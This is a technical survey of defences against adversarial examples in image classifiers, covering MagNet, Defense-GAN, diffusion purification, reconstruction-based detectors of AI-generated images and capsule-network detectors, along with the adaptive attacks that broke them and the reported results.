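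An autoencoder that rebuilds everything well has the opposite problem. It copies the perturbation along with the picture, so ae(x′) is close to x′ and the reconstruction error is small. The reformer then fails too, because its output still contains the perturbation. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, since it minimises reconstruction error on clean images without penalising accurate copies of adversarial ones. MagNet needs an autoencoder that accurately rebuilds clean images it hasn't seen, but not adversarial images that differ from them by a fraction of a percent.

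The design of MagNet's autoencoders doesn't force this distinction. On CIFAR-10, the hidden layers hold as many numbers as the image, 3,072, so the network doesn't have to compress anything. Meng and Chen trained it to remove a small amount of random noise, but adversarial perturbations aren't random.

### MagNet and feature squeezing on the same images

The feature squeezing paper tests MagNet's detectors on the same classifiers and attack images it uses for feature squeezing. It adjusts feature squeezing's thresholds so that both defences have the same false positive rate.

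| Dataset | False positive rate | MagNet | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all attack images | 0.40% | 91.8% | 69.1% |
| MNIST, successful attacks only | 0.40% | 95.6% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, all attack images | 1.28% | 50.4% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, successful attacks only | 1.28% | 50.5% | 61.9% |

MagNet clearly outperformed feature squeezing on digits but did worse on photographs. This fits the arithmetic above, since digits are simple enough for an autoencoder to rebuild with little error, which allows a tight threshold. The stricter false positive rates also reduced feature squeezing's detection rate, which had been far higher on successful attacks at its usual false positive rate of about 5%.

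The comparison covers only the detectors. MagNet's reformer can correct some of the images its detectors miss, so MagNet as a whole probably does better than 50% on CIFAR-10. But it needs an autoencoder trained for each dataset, while a squeezer needs no training.

### L1 attacks by an unaware attacker

The detectors and the reformer are meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses. As an attacker raises κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead, the image moves further from the original, which makes the reformer less effective and the detectors more effective. Meng and Chen noticed that robust accuracy dipped at intermediate values of κ, where the reformer had begun to fail and the detectors weren't yet working well, but they reported that it stayed above 80% on CIFAR-10.

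In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce results that good, even with the published training settings. They also found that EAD, the attack with an added L1 penalty, was far more effective than Carlini-Wagner. After each gradient step, EAD resets any pixel within β of its original value and moves the others back toward theirs by β. This concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that most affect the classifier's output.

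*On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports MagNet's robust accuracy at each setting, as a baseline for a detector that also uses the predicted label. The attacker in these tests didn't know about MagNet. The EAD columns use β = 0.1.

| κ | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
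| 0 | 98.7% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 11.7% | 50.3% | 26.4% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 12.1% | 48.0% | 26.8% |
| 30 | 96.2% | 22.5% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 33.1% | 72.3% | 45.3% |

The defence's accuracy dips much further than Meng and Chen reported. At its best settings, the EAD attack beat the defence about 90% of the time on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

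It is hard to say how visible these changes were. For their most successful MNIST attack, Lu and colleagues list an average L1 change of 0.43 and an average L2 change of 2.80. These figures can't both be right, because a change's L1 size is never smaller than its L2 size. If the L2 figure is correct, EAD changed the digits about twice as much as Carlini-Wagner did at its best setting, which would account for some of EAD's success.

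Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet. They added the two divergence detectors to the MNIST version, and separately widened the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256 to rebuild images better. The table gives EAD's best success rate against each version.

| Version of MagNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| Wider autoencoders | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Added divergence detectors | 55.6% | already included |
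| Both | 66.3% | already included |

The divergence detectors helped a lot but cut accuracy on clean digits from 99.1% to 97.8%. Widening the autoencoders improved the defence against Carlini-Wagner but made EAD more successful in every comparison. Better autoencoders may also copy some perturbations more faithfully, which would explain this result, but Lu and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly.

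### Attackers who know about MagNet

Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet would withstand an attacker who knew everything about it. An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a larger classifier, and the attacker can calculate gradients through all of it. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with no detectors and a reformer (MagNet's autoencoder) known to the attacker, accuracy fell to zero.

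Meng and Chen proposed keeping the choice of autoencoder secret. They trained eight together, adding a term to the training loss that favoured different outputs, and had MagNet pick one at random for each test. An attack built on one autoencoder almost always failed on the other seven, which left accuracy at 90% or more. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%. This is roughly the average of seven results near 93% and one of zero, so it depends entirely on attacks failing to transfer between autoencoders. They tested transfer only with κ = 0, the setting least likely to produce transferable attacks.

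Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, built an attack that did transfer. They knew MagNet's design but not its trained weights, so they trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for one image that would beat all of them. The attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

The term ℓⱼ falls as the target class's score overtakes the others after reformer j rebuilds the image. The last sum penalises any detector score Dⱼ above its threshold τⱼ. Carlini and Wagner set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, compared with 0.1% for the defender's, so that an image that passed theirs would probably pass the defender's as well.

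The attack reached its chosen target label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet increased the average L2 change the attack needed by only 37% on MNIST, from 1.64 to 2.25, and 50% on CIFAR-10, from 0.30 to 0.45. A change of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 is about the same as moving every colour value by 2/255.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a defence that trains a network to turn FGSM images back into clean ones. They ran their usual attack on the rebuilding network and the classifier together, and it succeeded every time. The attack found perturbations that the rebuilding network made worse, so the rebuilt images were further from the originals (an average distance of 5.8) than the adversarial images were (4.3).

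### Defense-GAN

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) tried to stop any of the perturbation from passing through the rebuilding step. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers, the latent code z, into an image. The second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the second network classifies as real. After training, every image the generator can produce should resemble the clean training images.

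To rebuild an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the latent code whose image is closest to it:

1. Pick R latent codes at random.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖₂².
3. Keep the best code found, z*.
4. Classify G(z*) instead of x. To use the method as a detector, reject x if ‖G(z*) − x‖₂² exceeds a threshold.

The number of restarts matters because the search often gets stuck. With 100 steps on MNIST, accuracy on clean digits was 70% with one starting point and nearly 100% with 20. On FGSM images built on a substitute network with a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy rose from 79.6% at 25 steps to 93.3% at 400, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the drop to long searches beginning to rebuild parts of the perturbation. Accuracy on clean images kept improving with more steps, so no single setting was best for both. They also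 found that the detector had trouble catching small perturbations when it could reject only a few clean images. MagNet's reconstruction-error detector has the same problem.

The search is slow. On a graphics card of the time, 50 steps from ten starting points took 0.17 seconds for one small greyscale image. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the 200 steps in the main tests took about 0.7 seconds.

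Complex images are a more serious obstacle, because the generator must be able to produce something close to every clean input. GANs were hard to train, and Samangouei and colleagues warned that a badly trained one would reduce accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. They tested Defense-GAN on digits, small greyscale images of clothing, and 64 by 64 pixel faces that the classifier sorted only by gender. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy was at least 91% on digits but between 75% and 82% on faces, compared with about 95% on faces without an attack. They gave no results for CIFAR-10.

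### Attacks on Defense-GAN

Samangouei and colleagues expected attackers who knew the defence to struggle, because they would have to calculate gradients back through every step of the search. Their own attack of this kind did poorly even with no limit on the L2 change. Athalye and colleagues, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took this as a sign that the gradients were failing. An attack with no limit can always replace the image with one from another class, so a low success rate usually means the attack has gone wrong.

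They avoided the search altogether by looking for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, minimising

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

This attack always found a digit close to the original that the classifier mislabelled. The average L2 change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. These results contradict the manifold assumption, at least for the manifold that this GAN had learned. A perfect search of the GAN's outputs would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel it.

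The real search isn't perfect, and it moved these images enough to restore most of the labels. Athalye and colleagues therefore used a second attack, which runs the real defence on the image but replaces the search with a simple approximation when calculating gradients. This attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%.

A later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes a stronger attack on Defense-GAN. The attack again searches among the generator's outputs, but adds random noise to each candidate and averages the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies. It therefore favours images that stay mislabelled when Defense-GAN rebuilds them slightly differently. Accuracy fell to 3% when the defence used 20,000 search steps, as in the tests by Athalye and colleagues, and to 5% with the 200 steps that Samangouei and colleagues recommended.

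These attacks allowed an L2 change of up to 4.0, the same as turning 16 black pixels white and almost three times the change needed to fool the undefended classifier. Defense-GAN may therefore offer some protection against smaller changes. But its inventors had reported high accuracy against an attack with no L2 limit, and that result did not hold up.

Jalal and colleagues also give a general argument about defences that replace an image with the nearest generated one. Suppose the generator can get within a distance η of both the clean image x and the attacked image x′, which are at most ε apart. Going from one generated image to x, then to x′, then to the other generated image covers at most η + ε + η, so

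‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε

If the defence gives x and x′ different labels, there must be two generated images within this distance that the classifier labels differently. The defence is safe only if the classifier is already robust on generated images. A poor generator makes η larger, so the classifier has to be robust to larger changes.

Jalal and colleagues found many such pairs for a classifier that predicts gender from faces. Some differed in small but meaningful ways, such as a trace of facial hair, so a few of the changed labels may have been partly justified. The generator was more useful for training a classifier than for cleaning its inputs. When they added similar pairs to the training data of an MNIST classifier, its accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 1.5 rose to 96.3%, compared with 91.9% for the best earlier method they tested.

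*MAD-VAE* (2020) makes the same criticism of Defense-VAE, which rebuilds images with a variational autoencoder. The clearest result for photographs concerns PixelDefend, which looks for a more probable image close to the input using a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Its inventors reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by approximating the gradients, as they had with Defense-GAN. They also added PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier and found the combination no more robust than the classifier alone.

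## Defences that denoise with a diffusion model

Defense-GAN needed a generator that could closely reproduce any clean image, and in 2018 no generator could do this for varied photographs. Diffusion models, which many image generators now use, do it much better. To train one, researchers add random noise to clean images, from a trace to enough to erase the picture, and train a network to predict the noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time.

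*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which runs only the last part of this process. It adds enough noise to an image to mask an adversarial perturbation but not the picture, then removes the noise and classifies the result. Researchers call this purification, a term that also covers Defense-GAN and other methods that clean an image with a generative model before classifying it. DiffPure works with existing diffusion models and classifiers, and neither needs training on adversarial examples.

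1. Choose a step t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Mix the input x′ with random noise u, drawn from a standard normal distribution:

x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · u

3. Run the denoising process from t* back to 0. Each small step removes some predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise, so the result differs from run to run.
4. Classify the result.

If β(s) is the rate at which noise enters at step s, then α = exp(−∫β(s)ds), with the integral running from 0 to t*, so α falls from 1 to almost 0 as t* rises.

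### The noise and the perturbation compared

For the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1, which is the first 100 of 1,000 noise steps. With the noise schedule in Lee and Kim (2023), *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, α is about 0.90, so the formula multiplies the image by 0.95 and the noise by 0.32.

These models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.16, or about 41/255, while the perturbation shrinks to 7.6/255. The typical noise in any single pixel value is more than five times as large as the perturbation.

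The perturbation is still detectable, however, because it covers 3,072 values. Someone who knew its pattern could multiply each value by the perturbation's sign at that position and add up the results. The perturbation's contribution to the sum would grow in proportion to the number of values, while the noise would grow only with the square root of that number, about 55. The pattern would stand out by about ten standard deviations. Reducing that to one standard deviation would require adding noise until about t* = 0.5, where the picture keeps only 28% of its contrast. At t* = 0.1, the noise alone hasn't destroyed the pattern, so DiffPure relies on the denoiser not restoring it.

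Nie and colleagues proved that the distribution of attacked images gets closer to that of clean images as more noise is added. Their proof doesn't show how close the two are at t* = 0.1. They also derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. This limit is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*, so it explains why too much noise does harm but doesn't guarantee that purification removes any of the perturbation.

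In practice, researchers choose t* by experiment. *ADBM* (2024) gives these results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under an attack that accounts for the purifier:

| Noise steps | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.4% | 42.2% |
| 120 | 91.0% | 44.5% |
| 150 | 87.9% | 49.0% |

Each extra step reduces accuracy on clean images. Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy rose up to 200 steps and then fell, as the noise began to erase what the picture showed. Nie and colleagues, using a weaker attack, had found that 100 steps or fewer worked best.

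### The 2022 results

In its first evaluation, DiffPure outperformed adversarial training, which no earlier purification method had matched. Nie and colleagues attacked it with AutoAttack, using gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it was 40.9%, compared with 37.9%. They measured robust accuracy on 512 images because attacking the purifier was so slow.

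DiffPure also worked against types of attack that weren't used in adversarial training. One classifier trained on L∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 19.2% against L2 attacks and 4.8% against attacks that slightly shift parts of the image. DiffPure scored 70.9% and 55.0%.

When the attacker didn't know about the purifier, the classifier labelled none of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images correctly on its own and 89.6% correctly with DiffPure. Accuracy with DiffPure on clean images was about the same, at 89.0%, so purification itself may have caused almost all the remaining errors. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that purification was too slow for real-time use and that diffusion models are sensitive to changes in colour.

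A test in the DiffPure paper casts doubt on the idea that purification works mainly by removing the perturbation. Replacing the random denoising process with an equivalent one that adds no fresh noise raised accuracy on clean images slightly but reduced robust accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%. If purification mainly removed the perturbation, the fresh noise shouldn't have mattered so much.

### Using purification to detect attacks

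DiffPure gives each image a new label and rejects none, but a defender can turn it into a detector by comparing the image before and after purification. The simplest comparison, the distance between the two images, has the same weakness as MagNet's reconstruction error, and the added noise makes it worse. At t* = 0.1 the noise has an L2 size of about 8.9, while a perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has a size of 1.74. Even if the denoiser removed four-fifths of the noise, the error left on a clean image would be as large as the perturbation.

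Comparing the classifier's outputs before and after purification works better, at least against an unaware attacker. This is feature squeezing with a diffusion model as the squeezer. Nie and colleagues didn't test it, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Purification corrected the label of 89.6% of attacked images, so a detector that rejects every image whose label changes would have caught at least that many. If the classifier alone is about 95% accurate on clean images, which is typical of its design, the fall to 89.0% after purification means that the label changed on at least 6% of them, giving a false positive rate slightly above the usual 5%.

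Some of these false alarms come from the diffusion model's training. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that a diffusion purifier pushes an unfamiliar image towards the closest images in its training data. The classifier may then mislabel a clean photograph that it would otherwise have labelled correctly. Average accuracy can hide this problem, but a detector that compares labels would reject the photograph.

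A third approach skips purification and uses the diffusion model to judge how unusual the image is. The network's noise prediction also gives an estimate of the "score", the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable:

score ≈ −(predicted noise) / √(1 − α)

In 2023, Shuhai Zhang and colleagues proposed averaging this over many amounts of added noise. They called the average the expected perturbation score and compared it with those of clean images. Computing the score takes less computation than purifying an image because it avoids the long chain of denoising steps, and attacking it should take less computation for the same reason.

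They made the comparison with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how different two groups of images are. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, use MMD without a diffusion model. If k(x, z) measures the similarity of two images, then for groups X and Z

MMD² = average k within X + average k within Z − 2 · average k between X and Z

If the groups come from the same distribution, the expected value is zero. Zhang and colleagues calculate k partly from the classifier's internal features and tune it on adversarial examples to separate attacked images from clean ones. The test works on batches, so a detector that rejects a suspicious batch may also throw out clean images. DDAD instead passes such a batch through a trained denoiser before classifying it.

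Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this to hold up against adaptive attacks. They prove that

error on attacked images ≤ error on clean images + d

where d, which runs from 0 to 2, measures how far apart the two distributions are. An attacker who makes the distributions similar enough to avoid detection also lowers d, which limits the errors the attack can cause. The gap in this argument is that the detector doesn't measure d. It estimates MMD from a small batch, and two groups can be almost completely distinct by the first measure and close by the second. An attacker only has to lower the MMD. Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier defences against adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but that is the accuracy of the whole system and not a detection rate.

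### Gradients through a hundred random steps

An adaptive attacker needs to know how changing each input pixel affects the label after purification. Calculating this exactly means working backwards through every denoising step, and each step runs a large neural network. With 100 steps, the standard method has to store the intermediate results of 100 network runs, which is more than most graphics cards can hold. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that these gradients can shrink towards zero or grow extremely large over so many steps, and that the random noise makes them different each time.

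Researchers first avoided the memory problem by using approximations, which made their attacks weaker. Many used BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues had used against Defense-GAN, and calculated gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which change images little. Diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximate gradients are badly wrong.

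Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and needs little memory. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They confirmed on a simple example that the error shrinks with the step size.

Lee and Kim attacked a version of the purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, which let them calculate gradients directly. They used PGD, averaged the gradients over 20 random runs, and then tested the resulting images on the full purifier. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.4% with adjoint gradients to 46.8% with theirs. Under AutoAttack, which many researchers treat as the standard test, it was 63.6% even with Lee and Kim's gradients, so a purifier tested only in the usual way could look more robust than it is.

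Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a purifier that steers each denoising step to keep the result close to the input. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when closeness is measured by the squared difference between pixels and when it is measured by structural similarity.

| Steering | Clean images | BPDA | PGD with better gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
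| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The three versions hardly differed under BPDA, but the stronger attack showed that steering had preserved the perturbation along with the picture. Keeping the picture without keeping the perturbation was also a problem for MagNet's autoencoders, and it would be one for a detector that compares images before and after purification.

### One purification or many

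Most tests could also miss successful attacks because they purified the final attacked image only once, and the random noise can change the label from one run to the next. If an image gets the wrong label in 20% of purifications, a single test will usually record it as safe, but an attacker who submits it ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out this risk in *DiffHammer* and also argued that averaging gradients over many random runs can weaken an attack.

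*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) dealt with both the gradients and the counting. It saves only the image at each denoising step and recomputes the rest when needed, which gives exact gradients with less memory. Others had used this technique, but Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in the earlier programs, including rounding errors that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. For purifiers that steer towards the input, the earlier programs had also left out gradients through the steering.

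The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, before and after these corrections. "Worst of ten" counts an attack as successful if any of ten purifications gives the wrong label.

| Defence and test | Earlier result | Kassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, one purification | 62.1% | 48.1% |
| GDMP, one purification | 24.5% | 19.5% |
| DiffPure, worst of ten | 36.9% | 17.2% |
| GDMP, worst of ten | 31.1% | 7.0% |

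With one purification, the corrected attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about the level Lee and Kim had found, but in only ten steps. Most of the further fall came from checking more than one purification. The worst-of-ten test favours the attacker because it draws new purifications after every attack step and stops at the first success, so some successes are probably luck. Kassis and colleagues therefore also tested a majority vote, in which the system purifies the image ten times and uses the most common label. DiffPure then kept 39.5% robust accuracy and GDMP 16.8%.

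The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the generation. Its robust accuracy was originally reported as 92.7%. When the attack included gradients through the steering, that fell to 25.8% under a majority vote and 2.7% when any wrong label counted as a failure.

Kassis and colleagues argue that these results occur because the denoiser is itself a neural network that an attacker can fool. The case for purification depends on the denoiser's output always looking like a natural image with the original content. But an attacker with accurate gradients can find an input that the denoiser turns into an image the classifier mislabels.

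They then built an attack to beat the majority vote. Most attacks change each pixel separately, which produces fine-grained patterns that noise can mask. Their low-frequency attack passes the perturbation through filters that blend neighbouring pixels, which changes the image in broad, smooth patches. A denoiser can't remove all such patches, because real pictures contain many of them. The attack left robust accuracy between 0% and 0.4% on ImageNet and between 0% and 3.1% on CIFAR-10, where the majority vote used 128 purified copies.

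This attack doesn't limit the change to each pixel, so its results aren't directly comparable with those at 8/255. Instead, it uses LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing their features in a neural network, and keeps the difference below a level that earlier work had found hard to notice. The results also aren't evidence for adversarial training over purification, because the same attack cut robust accuracy to 0.8% when Kassis and colleagues put an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure.

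### The defenders' replies

Lee and Kim proposed a stronger purifier along with their attack. It purifies each image eight times, adding little noise at first and more later, and combines the predictions from ten such runs. Robust accuracy rose from DiffPure's 46.8% to 55.8% under their PGD attack, but the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design reached 66.0%. They also found that putting DiffPure in front of one adversarially trained classifier reduced its robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, although Nie and colleagues had reported a gain from combining the two methods.

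The 55.8% may itself be too high because, as *ADBM* points out, Lee and Kim's shortcut doesn't give the full gradient. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which adjusts the amount of noise for each image, still uses the shortcut in all its experiments.

Other researchers have tried to make the denoiser remove perturbations instead of relying on randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who know which random numbers the purifier will use. It concludes that ordinary diffusion purifiers avoid attacks mostly through randomness and have little ability to remove a perturbation. This fits the drop that Nie and colleagues saw when they removed the fresh noise. Training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations improved robustness, but it gives up the advantage of not having to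 anticipate an attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purifiers of various kinds rarely restore the clean image and more often smooth the perturbation into a weaker one.

*TARO* (2026), a purifier tested on CIFAR-10, is the most direct response to the low-frequency attack. Two standard purifiers scored 0.0% under the attack, and TARO scored substantially higher. TARO also resisted images made to fool one of the standard purifiers, but this is a weak test because the attack was built for another defence. The main test averaged gradients over 20 random runs, while Kassis and colleagues had used 128 on the same dataset. Better gradients have often lowered such scores, so TARO's result needs independent testing.

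As of 2026, diffusion purification defends well against attackers who don't know about it but poorly against those who do. It keeps accuracy on clean images higher than earlier purifiers did, but nobody has shown that its remaining robustness would survive a stronger attack. Kassis and colleagues conclude that current versions are not a viable defence against adversarial examples.

These tests measured labels after purification, so they don't give detection rates. They do suggest that an attacker could beat a detector that compares labels before and after purification by fooling the classifier on both versions of the image at once, as He and colleagues did with feature squeezing. Fooling the classifier on the purified version is harder than fooling it on the unpurified one.

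### Reconstruction error in detectors of AI-generated images

Researchers also use reconstruction error to tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs. This is a different task from detecting attacks, since a generated picture needn't contain any perturbation. An image generator can usually rebuild its own pictures more accurately than photographs. A low error therefore suggests that a picture is generated, whereas in MagNet a high error suggests an attack.

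Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors in *Fragile Reconstruction*. DIRE measures the error in pixels after a full diffusion reconstruction, LaRE² measures it in a compressed version of the image, and AEROBLADE uses only the generator's autoencoder. For each of four generators, they tested 5,000 generated images and 5,000 photographs. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and could make changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to nearly 0%. Attacks built for one detector and tried on another left the second detector's accuracy at about 50%, because it put every image in the same class.

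Purifying the images with DiffPure's method didn't help. It removed the small errors that the detectors measure, which cut accuracy to between 51% and 63% even on unperturbed images. Adversarial training failed for DIRE, where robust accuracy stayed between 0% and 3.4%, but LaRE² reached between 23% and 90%, depending on the generator. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the signal. In DIRE, the attack changed the pattern of reconstruction errors by about 90% of its original size, which left the classifier little to learn from.

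In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked AEROBLADE and two related detectors by raising the reconstruction error of generated images until it resembled that of photographs. On 300 generated images and 100 photographs, changes of only 3/255 or 4/255 reduced the AUC to 0.5 or lower, which is no better than guessing. The attacker didn't need to know which detector was in use, because all three rely on the same kind of error.

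An attacker trying to get past MagNet needs to keep the reconstruction error low, so raising it would not help. The attacks by Jiang and colleagues are more relevant because they worked in both directions. To make AEROBLADE call a photograph generated, an attacker has to lower the photograph's reconstruction error below the threshold, and this succeeded almost every time with perturbations within 8/255. A small perturbation can therefore push reconstruction error either way, so a low error is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with an image. This doesn't prove that every reconstruction-based detector of adversarial examples will fail, because an attacker trying to evade one must also fool a classifier with the same perturbation.

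Demchenko and colleagues found one score that separated generated images from photographs better as the attack's perturbation grew. It measures how well a diffusion model can denoise the compressed image. Their attack didn't target it, so the result is weak evidence of how well the score would work against an attack that did.

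## Rebuilding the image from the predicted class

MagNet and DiffPure rebuild an image without using the classifier's label, so a detector based on reconstruction error has to detect the perturbation itself. Some detectors instead rebuild the image from the predicted label. If an attacker has caused a photograph of a cat to be classified as "dog", a decoder that can generate only dogs will reconstruct the photograph poorly, however small the perturbation is.

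Suppose the decoder can draw only images of the predicted class t, and let d be the L2 distance from the clean image to the closest of them. A perturbation of L2 size ε can bring the image closer to that class by at most ε, so

reconstruction error of the attacked image ≥ d − ε

If the closest picture of a dog is at a distance of 10 from the original image and the detector accepts errors up to 4, the attacker has to change the image by at least 6 to bring it within 4 of a picture of a dog. Small perturbations are therefore the easiest to catch, whereas they are the hardest for MagNet to catch. This holds only if the decoder can't produce images of other classes and the threshold is well below the distance between classes. Real detectors only partly meet these conditions.

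### DARCCC

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, used capsule networks, in which groups of neurons called capsules output vectors instead of single numbers. The last layer has one capsule for each class. The length of its vector shows how strongly the network recognises the class, and the vector's values, the "pose parameters", describe the particular example, such as the slant of a digit. A decoder learns to redraw each training image from the pose parameters of the correct class. The detector works as follows:

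1. Classify the image and find the winning capsule.
2. Set the pose parameters of all the other capsules to zero.
3. Decode what remains into an image.
4. Reject the input if its L2 distance from the decoded image exceeds the 95th percentile of distances for clean validation images.

The threshold gives a false positive rate of about 5% and requires no adversarial examples.

Frosst and colleagues also tried the method on two ordinary convolutional neural networks (CNNs) with the same number of parameters. In the masked CNN, they divided the last hidden layer into one group of neurons per class, and the decoder received only the predicted class's group. In the unmasked CNN, the decoder received the whole layer, so the reconstruction didn't depend directly on the label. The three networks were about equally accurate on clean images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing)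 and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers).

When the attacker used BIM without knowing about the detector, all three detectors caught some attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only the capsule network caught more than a few on SVHN. *DARCCC* plots these rates but doesn't list them. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) gives exact figures for the same three designs, using the undetected rate, which is the share of all attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. For untargeted attacks, this is one minus robust accuracy.

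The table shows how often targeted attacks by an unaware attacker went undetected. PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets.

| Dataset and attack | Capsule network | Masked CNN | Unmasked CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 10% | 28% | 19% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 26% | 37% | 81% |
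| SVHN, PGD | 46% | 90% | 86% |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 90% | 93% | 94% |

The PGD result on MNIST is weak evidence of the label's value, because the unmasked CNN also caught everything. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 has an L2 size of 8.4, the same as turning about 70 black pixels white. The label helped much more against Carlini-Wagner, where masking cut the CNN's undetected rate from 47% to 8% on MNIST and from 81% to 37% on Fashion-MNIST. The label made almost no difference on SVHN.

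A wrong label may not explain all the detections. When Frosst and colleagues decoded FGSM digits from each capsule, none produced a sensible picture, not even the capsule for the correct class. The attack had apparently scrambled the pose parameters, which would raise the reconstruction error whatever the label. The detector also flags images that nobody has attacked. When Qin and colleagues added artificial fog to MNIST digits, the capsule network mislabelled 84% of them, and its detector rejected nearly all of the mislabelled ones.

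### Attacks that also lower the reconstruction error

An attacker who knows about the decoder can calculate gradients through it. Frosst and colleagues did this with R-BIM, a version of BIM that also reduces the distance between the input and its reconstruction. Qin and colleagues used a similar attack, R-PGD, which alternates between two updates to the perturbation δ:

δ ← clip(δ + s · β · sign(∇ classification loss))

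δ ← clip(δ − s · (1 − β) · sign(∇ ‖r(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖₂))

Here s is the step size, r(x + δ) is the image decoded from the predicted class, and "clip" keeps δ within the budget. The first update pushes the image towards a wrong label, and the second makes the image and its reconstruction more alike. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Qin and colleagues tuned β, which balances the two updates, to get the most attacks past each detector.

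| Dataset | Capsule network, attacks reaching target | Capsule network, undetected | Masked CNN, undetected | Unmasked CNN, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.7% | 33.7% | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.7% | 29.8% | 72.0% or 84.4% | 88.4% |
| SVHN | 82.0% | 79.2% | 97.9% | 99.3% |

(Qin and colleagues give two different figures for the masked CNN on Fashion-MNIST.)

The capsule network did best on every dataset. On MNIST, attacks that tried to avoid detection reached their target less often than ordinary PGD, which succeeded 86% of the time. But on SVHN, the detector caught only about 3% of the attacks that reached their target, a lower rate than the 5% of clean images it rejects.

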